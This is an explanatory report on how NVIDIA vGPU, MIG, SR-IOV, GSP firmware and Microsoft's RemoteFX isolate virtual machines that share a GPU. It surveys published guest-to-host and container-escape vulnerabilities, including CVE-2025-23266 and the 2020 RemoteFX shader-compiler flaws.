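# Guest-to-host vulnerabilities in NVIDIA vGPU and GPU virtualization software

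## How virtual machines share a GPU

NVIDIA vGPU is software that lets several virtual machines use one physical graphics processing unit (GPU) at the same time. A virtual machine is a software-based computer with its own operating system, memory and devices, and it shares a server with other virtual machines. Cloud providers rent virtual machines to customers, or tenants, who usually know nothing about one another. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now do much of the computing for artificial intelligence. They are expensive, and sharing one among tenants makes it less likely to sit idle. However, a flaw in the software that divides up the GPU may let one tenant break out of its virtual machine and take over the server that the other tenants depend on.

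The host is the physical server and its privileged software. A guest is a virtual machine running on the host, and the hypervisor is the host software that creates guests and keeps them apart. In a guest-to-host escape, code inside a guest gains control over the host. A tenant may control everything inside its guest, including the device drivers and the kernel (the core of the operating system), so checks that run inside the guest cannot protect the host or other guests from that tenant.

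### How a hypervisor separates guests

In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted security guidance for hypervisors. Threatpost listed the five hypervisor functions in that draft: isolating virtual machines, emulating devices and controlling access to them, executing privileged operations for guests, managing the machines, and setting the parameters for interaction with the hypervisor. Apart from isolation, much of this is work that the host does for guests, so the host's code has to accept input from guests that may be hostile.

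The processor provides much of the isolation. Di Pietro and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security*, date its support for virtualization to 2005, when Intel and AMD introduced extensions that add a privilege level beneath the kernel's usual one. The guest's kernel stays at its usual level and runs as if it had full control of the machine, while the hypervisor runs at the new level and supervises access to the physical hardware. When a guest attempts an operation that the hypervisor has reserved, the processor suspends the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which can perform the operation, refuse it or imitate its effect.

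A guest program's memory addresses are translated twice. The guest's kernel keeps tables that translate them into what the guest treats as physical addresses. A second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can edit, translates those into real locations in the server's memory. Whatever the guest writes in its own tables, it cannot address a page of memory that the hypervisor has not given it.

Devices such as network cards and GPUs are harder to confine because they use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without the CPU copying the data. The tables that confine the CPU do not affect these accesses, so a guest that could program a device without restriction could make it overwrite the hypervisor's memory. Server makers prevent this with an IOMMU, hardware that applies a translation table to each device's memory accesses and blocks any that the table does not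 allow. Intel calls its version VT-d, and AMD calls its version AMD-Vi. Host software fills in the table, so a wrong entry can expose memory that the device should not reach.

If a guest needs a disk or a network card and the host does not hand over a real one, the host has to emulate it in software. Di Pietro and Lombardi describe the attack surface of virtualization, roughly the code an attacker can reach, as directly proportional to the amount of hardware or functionality that the host must provide in software. They add that no virtualization framework is immune to bugs, and that the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown bypassed even hardware-assisted isolation. Emulating a disk takes a fairly small program, but a GPU is far more complicated to emulate or share, so the way a guest gets access to one matters a great deal.

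### Why a container is usually the weaker boundary

Many AI services separate customers with containers instead. A container packages an application with only the libraries it needs. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that the host's kernel provides all other operating system functions. This keeps overhead low, so a provider can start a container in seconds. Di Pietro and Lombardi report that a server can hold orders of magnitude more applications in containers than in virtual machines.

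All the containers on a host share one kernel, so a single exploitable bug in it can expose all of them. *Multi-tenancy*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many servers, notes that containers also mount some file systems from the host, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel. Linux can restrict what a container may ask of the kernel, but the page warns that it is hard to write one set of rules that suits every workload on a shared cluster. For untrusted code, it suggests sandboxing, which typically means running each group of containers inside a virtual machine or on a substitute kernel. According to Google Cloud, the older practice was to put untrusted code in its own virtual machine and rely on the hypervisor to stop it escaping.

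The kernel developer James Bottomley has disputed the usual ranking, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He argued that with a hypervisor, the provider is responsible only for a relatively thin layer that emulates hardware, while the tenant is responsible for everything above it, including a whole kernel. Providers like virtual machines because this leaves them responsible for less code. They may claim that virtual machines make tenants more secure, but in Bottomley's view they are really shifting responsibility for the kernel to the tenants.

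This point about who has to do the patching is fair, since a tenant who neglects the guest's kernel gains little from the hypervisor when the attacker comes in over the network. It applies less to attacks from a hostile neighbour. For those, Bottomley separately measures the shared code that a system exposes to all its tenants, and the Linux kernel does badly by that measure because it exposes so many interfaces. The case for using virtual machines to separate tenants who don't trust each other therefore depends on the shared layer being thin. It is reasonable to call that layer thin for a guest with a virtual disk and network card, but much less obviously right for a guest with a GPU.

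### Ways to give a guest a GPU

GPUs are harder to share than processors or network cards, and Belkhiri and Dagenais (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments*, give several reasons. Designs differ widely between manufacturers. NVIDIA and others keep important drivers closed-source, which makes it difficult for outsiders to write virtualization software for their chips. Most GPUs also lack a built-in mechanism for sharing, so one process can hold the chip while others wait. Interrupting that process takes more work than on a CPU because a GPU has more cores and more state to save. Because of these obstacles, the company that makes the chip usually writes the sharing software too, and few people outside the company can read its code.

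The simplest option is passthrough, which gives a virtual machine a GPU without sharing. The host assigns the whole GPU to one guest, whose driver has exclusive use of it. NVIDIA notes that this mode bypasses the Virtual GPU Manager, the part of vGPU that runs on the host and serves the guests. The main protection is the IOMMU, which confines the GPU's DMA to that guest's memory. Belkhiri and Dagenais cite Google Cloud as a provider that uses passthrough. The drawbacks they name are that one GPU serves only one virtual machine, even if that machine barely uses it, and that the host cannot move a running guest to another server. Passthrough also has security weaknesses, because a tenant with direct control of a device can try to attack the server through it.

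With time-sliced vGPU, virtual machines take turns using the GPU's engines, but each has its own share of the memory. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, each vGPU receives a fixed amount of the GPU's memory when the host creates it and keeps exclusive use of that memory until the host destroys the vGPU. On NVIDIA's A16 board, for instance, an A16-4Q vGPU has 4,096 megabytes, and each physical GPU on the board can carry up to four of them. While one guest's processes run, they have exclusive use of the engines, and the other guests wait.

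The guest driver accesses the GPU directly for performance-critical work and sends management requests to the Virtual GPU Manager. Direct access makes vGPU fast enough to be commercially viable. The management route deserves more attention as an escape risk, because privileged host software reads messages that a hostile tenant may have written.

A vGPU can also run on a hardware partition. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with NVIDIA's Ampere generation, divides one GPU into up to seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own route through the memory system, including ports on the chip's internal interconnect, cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to memory, so one tenant can saturate its own share without slowing the others. When the host builds a vGPU on a MIG partition, the guest has exclusive use of the processors in that partition and runs in parallel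 with its neighbours instead of waiting for a turn. Two recent server cards, the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, also let guests take turns within a partition.

NVIDIA says that both the time-sliced and the MIG-backed modes provide strong hardware isolation of memory and faults. It suggests time slices for customers who do not need strict isolation of computing between virtual machines, and MIG for multi-tenant services that need predictable performance. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and they concern the chip. NVIDIA also supports MIG without virtual machines, for containers on an ordinary server. MIG divides the GPU, but a provider still has to decide how to separate the tenants' software.

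Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), which works together with vGPU on NVIDIA's hardware, is a standard that lets one device appear to the server as many. The host manages the device through a physical function and gives each guest a virtual function that looks like a separate device. If all DMA traffic from a shared GPU arrives under one identity, the IOMMU cannot distinguish one guest's accesses from another's, and something else has to keep the transfers apart. With virtual functions, the IOMMU can apply a different table to each guest. NVIDIA states that virtual functions enable full IOMMU protection for virtual machines with vGPUs. Belkhiri and Dagenais describe AMD's MxGPU as another implementation of SR-IOV. The standard does not specify how a manufacturer divides the memory and processors behind the functions, so two products with SR-IOV may isolate tenants quite differently.

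A host can also keep control of the GPU and run commands for the guest. In API remoting, a substitute library in the guest intercepts graphics or compute calls and sends them elsewhere for execution. Microsoft's *GPU paravirtualization* documentation describes a design that forwards calls at a lower level. The guest has no kernel-mode driver, memory manager or scheduler for the GPU. Instead, a Windows component in the guest sends each call as a message to its counterpart on the host, where the real driver acts on it. For guests in what Microsoft calls secure mode, Windows turns on IOMMU isolation and blocks most of the private calls that driver makers can define. This design needs few changes to existing drivers, but it passes guest data to a driver that runs in the host's kernel.

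These methods overlap with the categories in NIST's own guidance. When the institute revised NIST's *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* in 2018, it added paravirtualized devices, passthrough and "self-virtualizing" hardware, the family to which SR-IOV belongs. For a GPU, the differences that bear on security look like this:

| Method | Who else uses the chip | Host code the guest can reach | What the hardware enforces |
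|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Nobody at the same time; other tenants before and after | The hypervisor's code for assigned devices, without the Virtual GPU Manager | The IOMMU confines the GPU's DMA to the guest's memory |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Other guests, in turns | The Virtual GPU Manager | Separation of GPU memory and faults, by NVIDIA's account; IOMMU limits for each guest where the GPU has virtual functions |
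| MIG-backed vGPU | Other guests, in parallel on other partitions | The Virtual GPU Manager | Separate processors, cache and memory paths for each partition; IOMMU limits for each virtual function |
| SR-IOV in general | Other guests with virtual functions of the same device | The manufacturer's host driver, plus any manager that serves the guests | A separate IOMMU table for each virtual function; division of the chip itself varies by product |
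| Forwarding of calls | Other guests, and possibly the host's own programs | The code that receives the calls and the host's GPU driver | The ordinary isolation of the guest's CPU and memory; IOMMU isolation of the GPU in Microsoft's secure mode |

Switching from time slices to MIG gives a provider steadier performance and fewer shared circuits, but its guests still send management requests to the Virtual GPU Manager. Choosing a different hypervisor does not remove the manager either, because even a hypervisor with an excellent security record needs it for guests to share an NVIDIA GPU this way. For release 20 of vGPU, NVIDIA lists support for XenServer, VMware vSphere, Nutanix AHV, two Microsoft platforms and several versions of Linux with its built-in hypervisor, KVM.

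### The advice to use virtual machines

The most direct recommendation for shared AI clouds comes from researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, who have spent several years breaking out of containers at AI providers. In Black Hat's *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a set of slides from the 2025 security conference, they showed where an escape could lead at the provider DigitalOcean. A malicious container gave access to the server beneath it, and that server held powerful credentials for the cluster, which opened the way to customers' secrets, source code and models. They had found a similar route at Replicate, a service that runs AI models for its customers. The underlying flaw in NVIDIA's software, CVE-2024-0132, has since had a fix. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a vulnerability.)

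The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs and drivers, and many cloud AI services depend on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, describes another flaw in the toolkit, which let a malicious container gain full administrative control of the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

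The flaw was in how the toolkit prepared a container to start. Container software can run small helper programs, called hooks, at set points in a container's life, and the toolkit used one to set up compatibility with CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. This hook ran on the host with high privileges and inherited environment variables, which are settings that influence how a program runs, from the container's image. Whoever built the image could therefore use those variables to make the hook load code from the image. The attack required no memory corruption or kernel flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists privilege escalation, data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service among the possible results.

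The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15. The flaw affected versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook. Wiz considered the danger greatest for managed services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers, because one customer could reach the data and models of every other customer on the same server. The attack arrived inside an image that the service had agreed to run, so servers were at risk whether or not they were exposed to the internet.

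The Wiz researchers concluded that containers "should not be relied upon as the sole means of isolation". They advised anyone designing a multi-tenant service to assume that a vulnerability exists and add "at least one strong isolation barrier, such as virtualization". Wiz sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but it based this advice on escapes it carried out itself, and the advice agrees with what the Kubernetes maintainers recommend for untrusted code. In 2018, Di Pietro and Lombardi had similarly judged that containers could not guarantee adequate protection in many multi-tenant settings.

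If a provider had followed the advice and put each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, the toolkit would have run in the guest. A customer who exploited it would have gained full control of a virtual machine they were already renting, without affecting other customers.

Virtual machines, like containers, need software to connect them to a GPU. Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, is a ready-made way to follow Wiz's advice. Its documentation, *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*, offers passthrough and both time-sliced and MIG-backed vGPU. An operator who chooses vGPU removes the toolkit, which contained the 2025 flaw, from its privileged position but exposes the Virtual GPU Manager to tenants. The manager is also NVIDIA software that runs on the host and handles requests from untrusted code.

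The Kubernetes maintainers suggest that, in more extreme cases, an operator may give each tenant a dedicated cluster, possibly on dedicated hardware if virtual machines do not seem an adequate boundary. Dedicated hardware is expensive, especially with GPUs, so most providers will want to know how well virtual machines isolate tenants.

The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for isolation to hold. For a guest without a GPU, it consists mainly of the processor, the hypervisor and a few emulated devices. Passthrough adds the IOMMU, its configuration and the GPU itself. A shared vGPU adds the Virtual GPU Manager and the NVIDIA driver on the host, and call forwarding adds a large part of a graphics driver. Wiz's advice depends on these additions being sound. The published flaws and attacks can be used to test this by identifying which code must be correct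 for each method and how often that code has failed.

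## The NVIDIA host software that handles a guest's requests

On a Linux server, the Virtual GPU Manager consists of a driver in the host's kernel, a background process that loads a library called the vGPU plugin, and a module that connects them to the hypervisor. On newer GPUs, firmware on the chip does part of the work that the server's CPU used to do. These parts run with different privileges, and a message from a guest can pass through several of them before the guest gets a reply.

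Qian (2021), a security researcher at the Chinese company Tencent, analyzed the version of the host software that served older GPUs in a Black Hat talk, *Another Road Leads to the Host*. He had to work out much of the design from compiled files. For the newer version, the best public evidence is a series of patches that Zhi Wang, an engineer at NVIDIA, has been proposing for the Linux kernel since 2024.

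### The parts and their privileges

The host kernel driver has the most control over the GPU. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), such a driver normally allocates GPU memory, submits commands, switches the GPU between programs and sets up the page tables that keep programs' data separate. Most requests from the plugin end up in the driver's Resource Manager. The driver runs in kernel mode, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole host.

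The vGPU plugin runs outside the kernel, inside a process named nvidia-vgpu-mgr. Qian found that this process starts when a guest with a vGPU starts, and that it runs as root, the Linux account with full administrative rights. An attacker who takes over the plugin is therefore already very close to controlling the host, even though keeping the plugin out of the kernel could in principle limit the damage from a mistake in it.

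On Linux with KVM, the link to the hypervisor is VFIO, a kernel framework that lets an ordinary program use a device within limits set by the IOMMU. The program is usually QEMU, which runs as one process per guest and emulates the rest of the virtual machine's hardware. According to *VFIO based vGPU*, a 2016 design discussion, VFIO handles passthrough by mapping the guest's memory into the IOMMU so the device can reach it, and QEMU uses VFIO to handle the device's configuration and interrupts. The draft design for vGPU kept the same interface to QEMU.

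Manufacturers can also extend VFIO with code for their own devices, known as a variant driver. The interface for these drivers dates to Linux 5.16, according to *Enable VFIO devices with kernel variant drivers*, an OpenStack planning document. Wang (2025), in *vfio/nvidia-vgpu*, proposes a variant driver that runs in the host's kernel and lets an administrator choose a type of vGPU, create and destroy vGPUs, and move a running guest to another server. In code published by NVIDIA (2025), the driver keeps a 4,096-byte copy of the PCI configuration space, the registers through which an operating system identifies and sets up a device. Guests expect to be able to write to some of those registers, so the driver has to determine which changes to allow.

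VFIO is part of Linux, so other hypervisors need a different link. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager package for VMware vSphere installs into VMware's closed-source hypervisor. A separate package for XenServer (formerly Citrix Hypervisor) installs into the control domain, a privileged virtual machine that runs drivers for the other virtual machines. Much less is public about how a guest's message travels on these two platforms than on Linux.

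The last part is the GPU System Processor (GSP), a processor on the GPU that NVIDIA introduced with its Turing generation. Its firmware now does resource management that the host driver once did. Lin and colleagues count the GSP among the GPU's privileged components, alongside the unit that translates memory addresses. The CPU's privilege levels do not apply to the GSP. The IOMMU can limit which server memory the GSP reaches, but inside the GPU the firmware must be able to manage every guest's resources.

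### Work that bypasses the host software

According to NVIDIA, the guest's driver has direct access to the GPU, as it would with a passed-through GPU. A program places its commands in a queue called a channel, and one of the GPU's engines reads them. The host has to set limits first, which in Wang's draft documentation it does by reserving a pool of channel identifiers for vGPUs and allocating each vGPU's memory. The guest can then keep the GPU busy for long periods without any host software reading its commands.

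The host does not read this direct traffic, so the IOMMU and the GPU's memory management unit, which translates the addresses that a guest's programs use, have to confine it. Both depend on tables that software fills in, and some of the guest's requests change those tables. An error in handling one of these fairly rare management requests can therefore remove the protection around all the direct traffic.

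The host mediates the guest's other operations. Qian lists messages the guest driver sends to report its version, register a program as a client, create a handle for a device, change the GPU's page tables and check how busy the engines are. The host also handles resets, configuration registers and moving a guest between servers. It accepts a much narrower set of requests than in designs that forward a guest's graphics calls to the host's driver, though a few of them are powerful.

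### A memory request on an older GPU

Suppose a program in a guest needs more GPU memory. The vGPU has a fixed share, which no message should be able to enlarge. The guest driver may still need the host to register an object or change a page table so that the program can use the memory. To do this it sends a remote procedure call (RPC), a structured message by which one piece of software has another carry out a task. Qian's account of the older design gives this sequence:

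1. The guest driver writes the message into memory that it shares with the host. A 32-byte header holds a signature, the size of the message and a command number. The parameters follow.
2. The VFIO module notifies the host process, and the plugin copies up to 4,096 bytes into a buffer of its own.
3. The plugin checks that the size falls within the limits, that the signature is correct and that it can parse the message on this system.
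4. The command number selects a handler, a function written for that kind of request. The handler has to check the parameters.
5. The handler passes the request to the host kernel driver through an ioctl, a system call that carries a command for a particular device.
6. The Resource Manager in the kernel driver does the work and returns a result.
7. The plugin copies the result into the message buffer, adds error information if something went wrong, and returns it to the guest driver, which has been waiting.

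The host software needs to check guest data at nearly every step. The copy in step 2 should come before the checks in step 3 because the guest can still write to the shared memory. If the plugin checked a message there and read it again later, the guest could change the size in between.

The header check is simple, and the handlers do the harder checks. For example, the message that reports the guest's driver version contains several strings, each with its own length field. One of these lengths can be false even when the message's total size is valid. The generic code in step 3 cannot catch this without knowing the layout of every message. Qian's partial list includes command numbers as high as 60, which suggests dozens of handlers, each with its own rules.

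The plugin handles a DMA control request in several steps. According to Qian, it first checks that the command is legal and that the handles in the message are valid. It then allocates a buffer whose size depends on the command, copies the guest's parameters into it, calls the kernel driver and copies the results back. Qian found that the copy into the buffer had no proper limit in some cases, a flaw that NVIDIA fixed in April 2021.

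The kernel driver has to check the request again because much of the content still comes from the guest, even though the ioctl comes from a root process that belongs to NVIDIA's own software. If the plugin has checked a handle but not the memory range that goes with it, the kernel driver is the last software that can reject the request.

A handler that fills only part of a reply may send the guest whatever was left in the rest of the buffer, such as an address from the host's memory. The error path also interprets the guest's message a second time. Qian fuzzed that code, sending it large numbers of artificial messages, and found one crash, which a newer version had already fixed.

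### The same request with SR-IOV and GSP firmware

Older GPUs use what Linux calls mediated devices, which are imitation PCI devices that host software presents to guests. According to Open-IOV's *Virtual I/O Internals*, a community reference, with mediated devices software defines how the GPU's memory unit separates guests, whereas firmware does so with SR-IOV. Mediated devices also lack the separate DMA identities that the IOMMU uses to distinguish guests.

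NVIDIA did not introduce SR-IOV and the GSP at the same time, so some cards have only part of the newer design. Krummrich (2024), replying to Wang in *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support*, quotes a proposal that covers the Ada generation, where each vGPU uses a virtual function and the host relies on GSP firmware.

Before a guest with this kind of vGPU starts, the administrator enables the virtual functions and picks a vGPU type for one of them. Wang's documentation lists ten types for the RTX 6000 Ada, from 1Q to 48Q. The host uploads a description of the type to the firmware and reserves memory and channels. It also reserves a management heap, which Wang describes as a block of GPU memory that the firmware and the host share for messages and logs. Finally, it has the firmware start a task for the new vGPU.

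Wang (2024), in *vfio/vgpu_mgr*, distinguishes the GSP plugin, which runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), from the CPU plugin, which remains on the host, and documents how the two communicate. The host copies a request's parameters into a message buffer and writes the request type and a new sequence number into a control buffer. It then writes to a "doorbell" register to alert the GSP. The GSP plugin carries out the request and writes the result code and the same sequence number to a response buffer. The host polls that buffer until the sequence numbers match, and gives up after about two minutes.

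Each of the three buffers holds 4,096 bytes. Comments in the code mark the control buffer as read-only for the GSP plugin and the response buffer as read-only for the CPU plugin, while both may write to the message buffer. The hardware does not appear to enforce these labels. When a vGPU starts, the host waits for a particular value in the control buffer that shows the GSP plugin is running, so the firmware must be able to write there. Neither side can safely assume that a value will stay the same between two reads.

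The host can send the GSP plugin 14 types of message, half of which concern moving a guest to another server. Others reset the vGPU, pass on access to a virtual function's registers, or update whether the virtual function may start its own DMA transfers. The setup message has a field for the type of hypervisor, which suggests NVIDIA wrote the firmware to work with more than one.

The guest's memory request takes a different route. Wang's patch covers the host's messages, not the guest's, but some of its fields show where guest data arrives. In the response buffer, the GSP plugin reports to the host the guest's RPC version and a licence state received from the guest. The firmware therefore appears to read the guest's messages first and pass on only what the host needs. For a memory request, the guest driver would send an RPC through its virtual function, the GSP plugin would check it, and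 the firmware's version of the Resource Manager would carry it out and return the result.

The firmware keeps some of this work separate for each guest. Its Resource Manager gives each virtual function its own heap, according to an explanation by Wang that Courbot (2026) quotes in *gpu*, a reply on a Linux mailing list. These heaps lie in a memory region that the hardware locks once the GSP has started. Separate heaps should make it harder for a mistake in one guest's bookkeeping to damage another's, although all the guests still depend on the same firmware.

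The newer design moves many of the checks from the host to the GSP plugin, which has to validate the guest's message much as the older plugin did. The host then has to validate what the firmware returns, because some of it may have come from the guest. For example, the response buffer includes the width, height and memory position of the picture on the virtual machine's console screen, and host software that used false values could read beyond the picture. When a guest moves to another server, the new host also has to check the saved state it loads, because the guest helped to produce it.

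The host kernel driver also sends its own requests to the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes a command queue in one direction and a status queue in the other. A queue element can occupy up to 16 pages of memory, including its headers, and the sender splits larger messages into several elements. The receiver then has more lengths to check and must join the pieces correctly. The code that marks a continuation has "VGPU" in its name, so NVIDIA may have adapted a message format it already used for guests.

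The main gain for the provider is that a mistake in reading a guest's RPC no longer has to happen inside a root process on the server. An attacker who exploits the GSP plugin first gets code running on the GPU, and needs a further step to control the host. But the attacker could still endanger other tenants who share the GPU, because their data is in its memory. The further step may also be possible, since Lin and colleagues went from control of GPU memory to control of the host's kernel even with the IOMMU turned on, though they worked on an ordinary GPU without vGPU.

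### Which parts are open and which are closed

When Qian examined the host software in 2021, NVIDIA published source code for only part of the kernel driver. That part included the function that receives ioctls, but the Resource Manager code behind it came as a compiled file. The background process and the vGPU plugin were entirely closed source.

NVIDIA has opened much more of the kernel driver since then. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Armstrong (2024) announced a move to modules published under the MIT and GPL licences. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, these open modules are the default, and Blackwell and later GPUs work only with them. An early release did not support vGPU, but a Debian list of changed files shows vGPU manager files in the source of a later release.

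A provider still cannot build a complete vGPU host from source. Cozystack's guide *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* tells operators of the cloud platform to obtain the proprietary vGPU Manager driver from NVIDIA and package it themselves. According to NVIDIA, even the ordinary open modules need GSP firmware and other driver components from the matching release.

| Part of the trusted computing base | Where it runs | What outsiders can read |
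|---|---|---|
| KVM and VFIO | Host kernel | Source |
| QEMU | A process on the host for each guest | Source |
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Host kernel | Source for the ordinary open modules; the vGPU host package is proprietary |
| nvidia-vgpu-mgr and the vGPU plugin | Host process, running as root in Qian's study | Compiled files |
| GSP firmware and GSP plugin | Privileged processor on the GPU | Compiled files, with some message formats in published code |
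| Wang's proposed VFIO driver | Host kernel | Source |
| VMware's hypervisor | Host | Compiled files |

The GPU and the IOMMU belong on the list too.

There is little public information about the size of these parts. The clearest figure comes from the 2024 proposal, which added 3,702 lines across 37 files. More than 600 of those lines are definitions taken from NVIDIA's header files. Wang had tested the code with one virtual machine and simple 3D graphics, so a finished product will probably need more code. In the patch discussion, *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support*, an NVIDIA engineer called the patches a first attempt at "thin host infrastructure" and said NVIDIA intended a real product.

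The code to review is only a few thousand lines long, partly because the firmware does so much. No comparable count for the GSP firmware or the older plugin seems to be public. Wang says that the firmware's normal heap is far too small for vGPU, and one of the preset sizes is 174 megabytes. Heap size is only a rough hint of code size, because it measures the data the firmware may hold, which could be large even if the program is compact.

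The open host driver is also unfinished. *vGPU Upstream Plan* (Wang, 2025) divides the work into three stages: starting the GSP with vGPU enabled, starting a vGPU, and starting virtual machines that use it. Krummrich accepted patches for the first stage into a Linux development branch in July 2026 (*gpu*, 2026). When all three stages are complete, outsiders will be able to read much more of the host's code, but the GSP plugin will still be closed unless NVIDIA publishes it.

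### What closed code keeps outsiders from checking

Closed code takes more effort to study. Qian had to disassemble the plugin to work out the structure of its messages, alter the compiled guest driver to send test messages, and copy the error-handling code out of the plugin to fuzz it. Lin and colleagues could more easily find where NVIDIA's driver places GPU page tables, because they were able to modify the published driver to print the locations.

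Few cloud providers could repeat Qian's work for every release. Without the source, a provider cannot easily tell whether each handler checks all of its lengths, or whether a mistake NVIDIA fixed in one handler remains in another. It also cannot rebuild the plugin with tools that detect memory errors, or compare the compiled file with code that someone else has reviewed. It has to rely on NVIDIA's testing and on the few researchers willing to reverse-engineer binaries.

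Findings from reverse engineering can also go out of date. Airlie (2024), who works on Linux graphics drivers, objected in *vfio/vgpu_mgr* to one of Wang's patches because it used the GSP firmware's interface directly. Airlie pointed out that NVIDIA does not guarantee a stable interface, so a new release could add a parameter and break the kernel's code. Such a change could also make part of an outsider's description of the messages wrong.

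Published code can have serious flaws too. Lin and colleagues reached the host's kernel by corrupting data that the GPU could write and the kernel driver trusted. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit was open source when Wiz found that a container could use it to take over a host. People can review published code, but they may not, or may miss the flaw. Keeping code closed doesn't stop a skilled attacker either, since Qian found a way from a guest to the host mostly by studying binaries.

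Whether a part in the table is open or closed therefore doesn't show whether it is safe. The case for publishing the plugin and the firmware is that more people could test them and customers could judge the checks for themselves.

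## RemoteFX and other designs that run guest commands in the host driver

In call forwarding, the host's ordinary GPU driver carries out a guest's graphics commands. This can work with a GPU that has no hardware support for virtualization, but it lets a hostile guest choose much of the input to a large, complicated piece of host software.

Shaders, which are small programs that run on the GPU, are the most troublesome input. Pixel shaders compute the color of each pixel, and compute shaders do general calculations. On Windows, an application normally supplies a shader as bytecode, a compact form that does not depend on the make of the GPU. The driver's compiler, which runs on the CPU, translates the bytecode into the GPU's own instructions. Declarations in the bytecode state which registers and buffers the shader will use and how large they are. If the compiler calculates a memory address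 from one of these numbers without checking the number first, a false value can make the compiler write to the wrong place in memory.

On an ordinary PC, the compiler runs in the same process as the application that supplied the shader, so a malformed shader mostly harms that application. With call forwarding, the compiler runs in a process on the host, so a malformed shader may let a guest escape. The IOMMU cannot prevent this because the damage happens in the CPU's memory, possibly before the GPU runs the shader.

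### How RemoteFX shared a GPU

RemoteFX vGPU was a feature of Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, not a version of NVIDIA vGPU. According to Microsoft's *KB4570006*, a support notice about its removal, the feature first appeared in Windows 7. Its main use was remote desktops, where each user works in a virtual machine on a server and sees its screen over the network.

*RemoteFX for VMs* (Cherry, 2011) described how RemoteFX processed a guest's graphics. The guest had a virtual GPU that looked to applications like a real one compatible with DirectX 9, a version of Microsoft's graphics interface. The virtual GPU sent the data over the VMBus, Hyper-V's channel between guests and the host, to a component called Render, Capture and Compress, and did no drawing itself. The host ran one copy of this component for each virtual machine, and each copy used the physical GPU as a local application would.

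Guests gained access to more of the driver over time. Microsoft's *Understanding and Evaluating RemoteFX vGPU on Windows Server 2012 R2* (2014) describes support for DirectX versions up to 11.1 and for compute operations as well as graphics. Microsoft's *Plan for GPU acceleration in Windows Server* also lists OpenGL 4.4 and OpenCL 1.1, two more interfaces for programming a GPU.

According to the same planning page, RemoteFX needed no special server hardware, whereas passthrough needs a server with an IOMMU. RemoteFX didn't need one because the guest never controlled a device and so had no DMA to confine. This made RemoteFX easy to install on older servers, but guest isolation depended on software, including a driver that Microsoft had not written.

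### The flaws of 2020 and the removal of RemoteFX

On July 14, 2020, Microsoft disclosed six RemoteFX vulnerabilities (CVE-2020-1032, CVE-2020-1036 and CVE-2020-1040 to CVE-2020-1043). The advisory for the first, *Hyper-V RemoteFX vGPU Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020), says that RemoteFX failed to validate input from a guest properly. An attacker could run a specially made application in the guest to attack "certain third-party video drivers" on the host and then execute code there. At the time, Microsoft knew of no attacks using this flaw and rated exploitation as less likely.

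Piotr Bania of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, was credited with the discovery. He had found the mistakes in graphics drivers from Intel and AMD. Cisco Talos' *Intel IGC64.DLL shader functionality DCL_INDEXABLETEMP code execution vulnerability* (2020) traces CVE-2020-1040 to Intel's shader compiler. A shader can declare a set of temporary registers and give the set a number. Intel's compiler used that number to calculate a memory address and then wrote to it, so whoever supplied the shader could control where the compiler wrote.

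Two more of Microsoft's six CVE numbers cover flaws in the same Intel library, and either flaw could lead to code execution. Cisco Talos' *Intel IGC64.DLL shader functionality realloc code execution vulnerability* (2020) describes CVE-2020-1041, in which a shader could corrupt a pointer, a stored memory address. CVE-2020-1042 is a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice, according to Cisco Talos' *Intel IGC64.DLL Shader Functionality HeapReAlloc code execution vulnerability* (2020).

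The companies disagreed about who should fix the problem. MalwareTips' *Multiple vulnerabilities in RemoteFX affects, AMD, Intel chips*, a forum copy of the Talos announcement, says that AMD released patches, while Intel declined to issue an update or assign CVE numbers. Hyper-V operators with Intel GPUs therefore had no driver fix to install. A driver maker may rate such a bug lower than a hypervisor maker does, because on an ordinary laptop it mostly endangers the program that supplied the shader.

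Microsoft did not patch RemoteFX either. Its July update disabled the feature, with Microsoft saying that the vulnerabilities were "architectural in nature" and that newer versions of Windows had already deprecated it. Administrators who still needed RemoteFX could turn it back on until the updates of April 13, 2021 removed it from all the affected versions. After that, anyone who had a virtual machine with a RemoteFX adapter had to remove the adapter before restarting the machine.

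Microsoft had already stopped developing RemoteFX when these flaws became public, and the disclosures hastened its end. Microsoft's pages give different dates for the end of development. The 2020 advisory says that the company announced it in October 2019, but TechTarget's *RemoteFX vGPU put out to pasture as Microsoft RDP grows up* reports that a Microsoft document from May 2018 listed RemoteFX vGPU among the features the company was no longer developing. Microsoft also says that it dropped the feature from Windows 10 version 1809 and Windows Server 2019.

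Microsoft recommended replacing RemoteFX with Discrete Device Assignment, its name for passthrough, which requires Windows Server 2016 or later. For older servers, its only advice was not to use RemoteFX. The change was expensive for anyone who had shared one GPU among many desktops.

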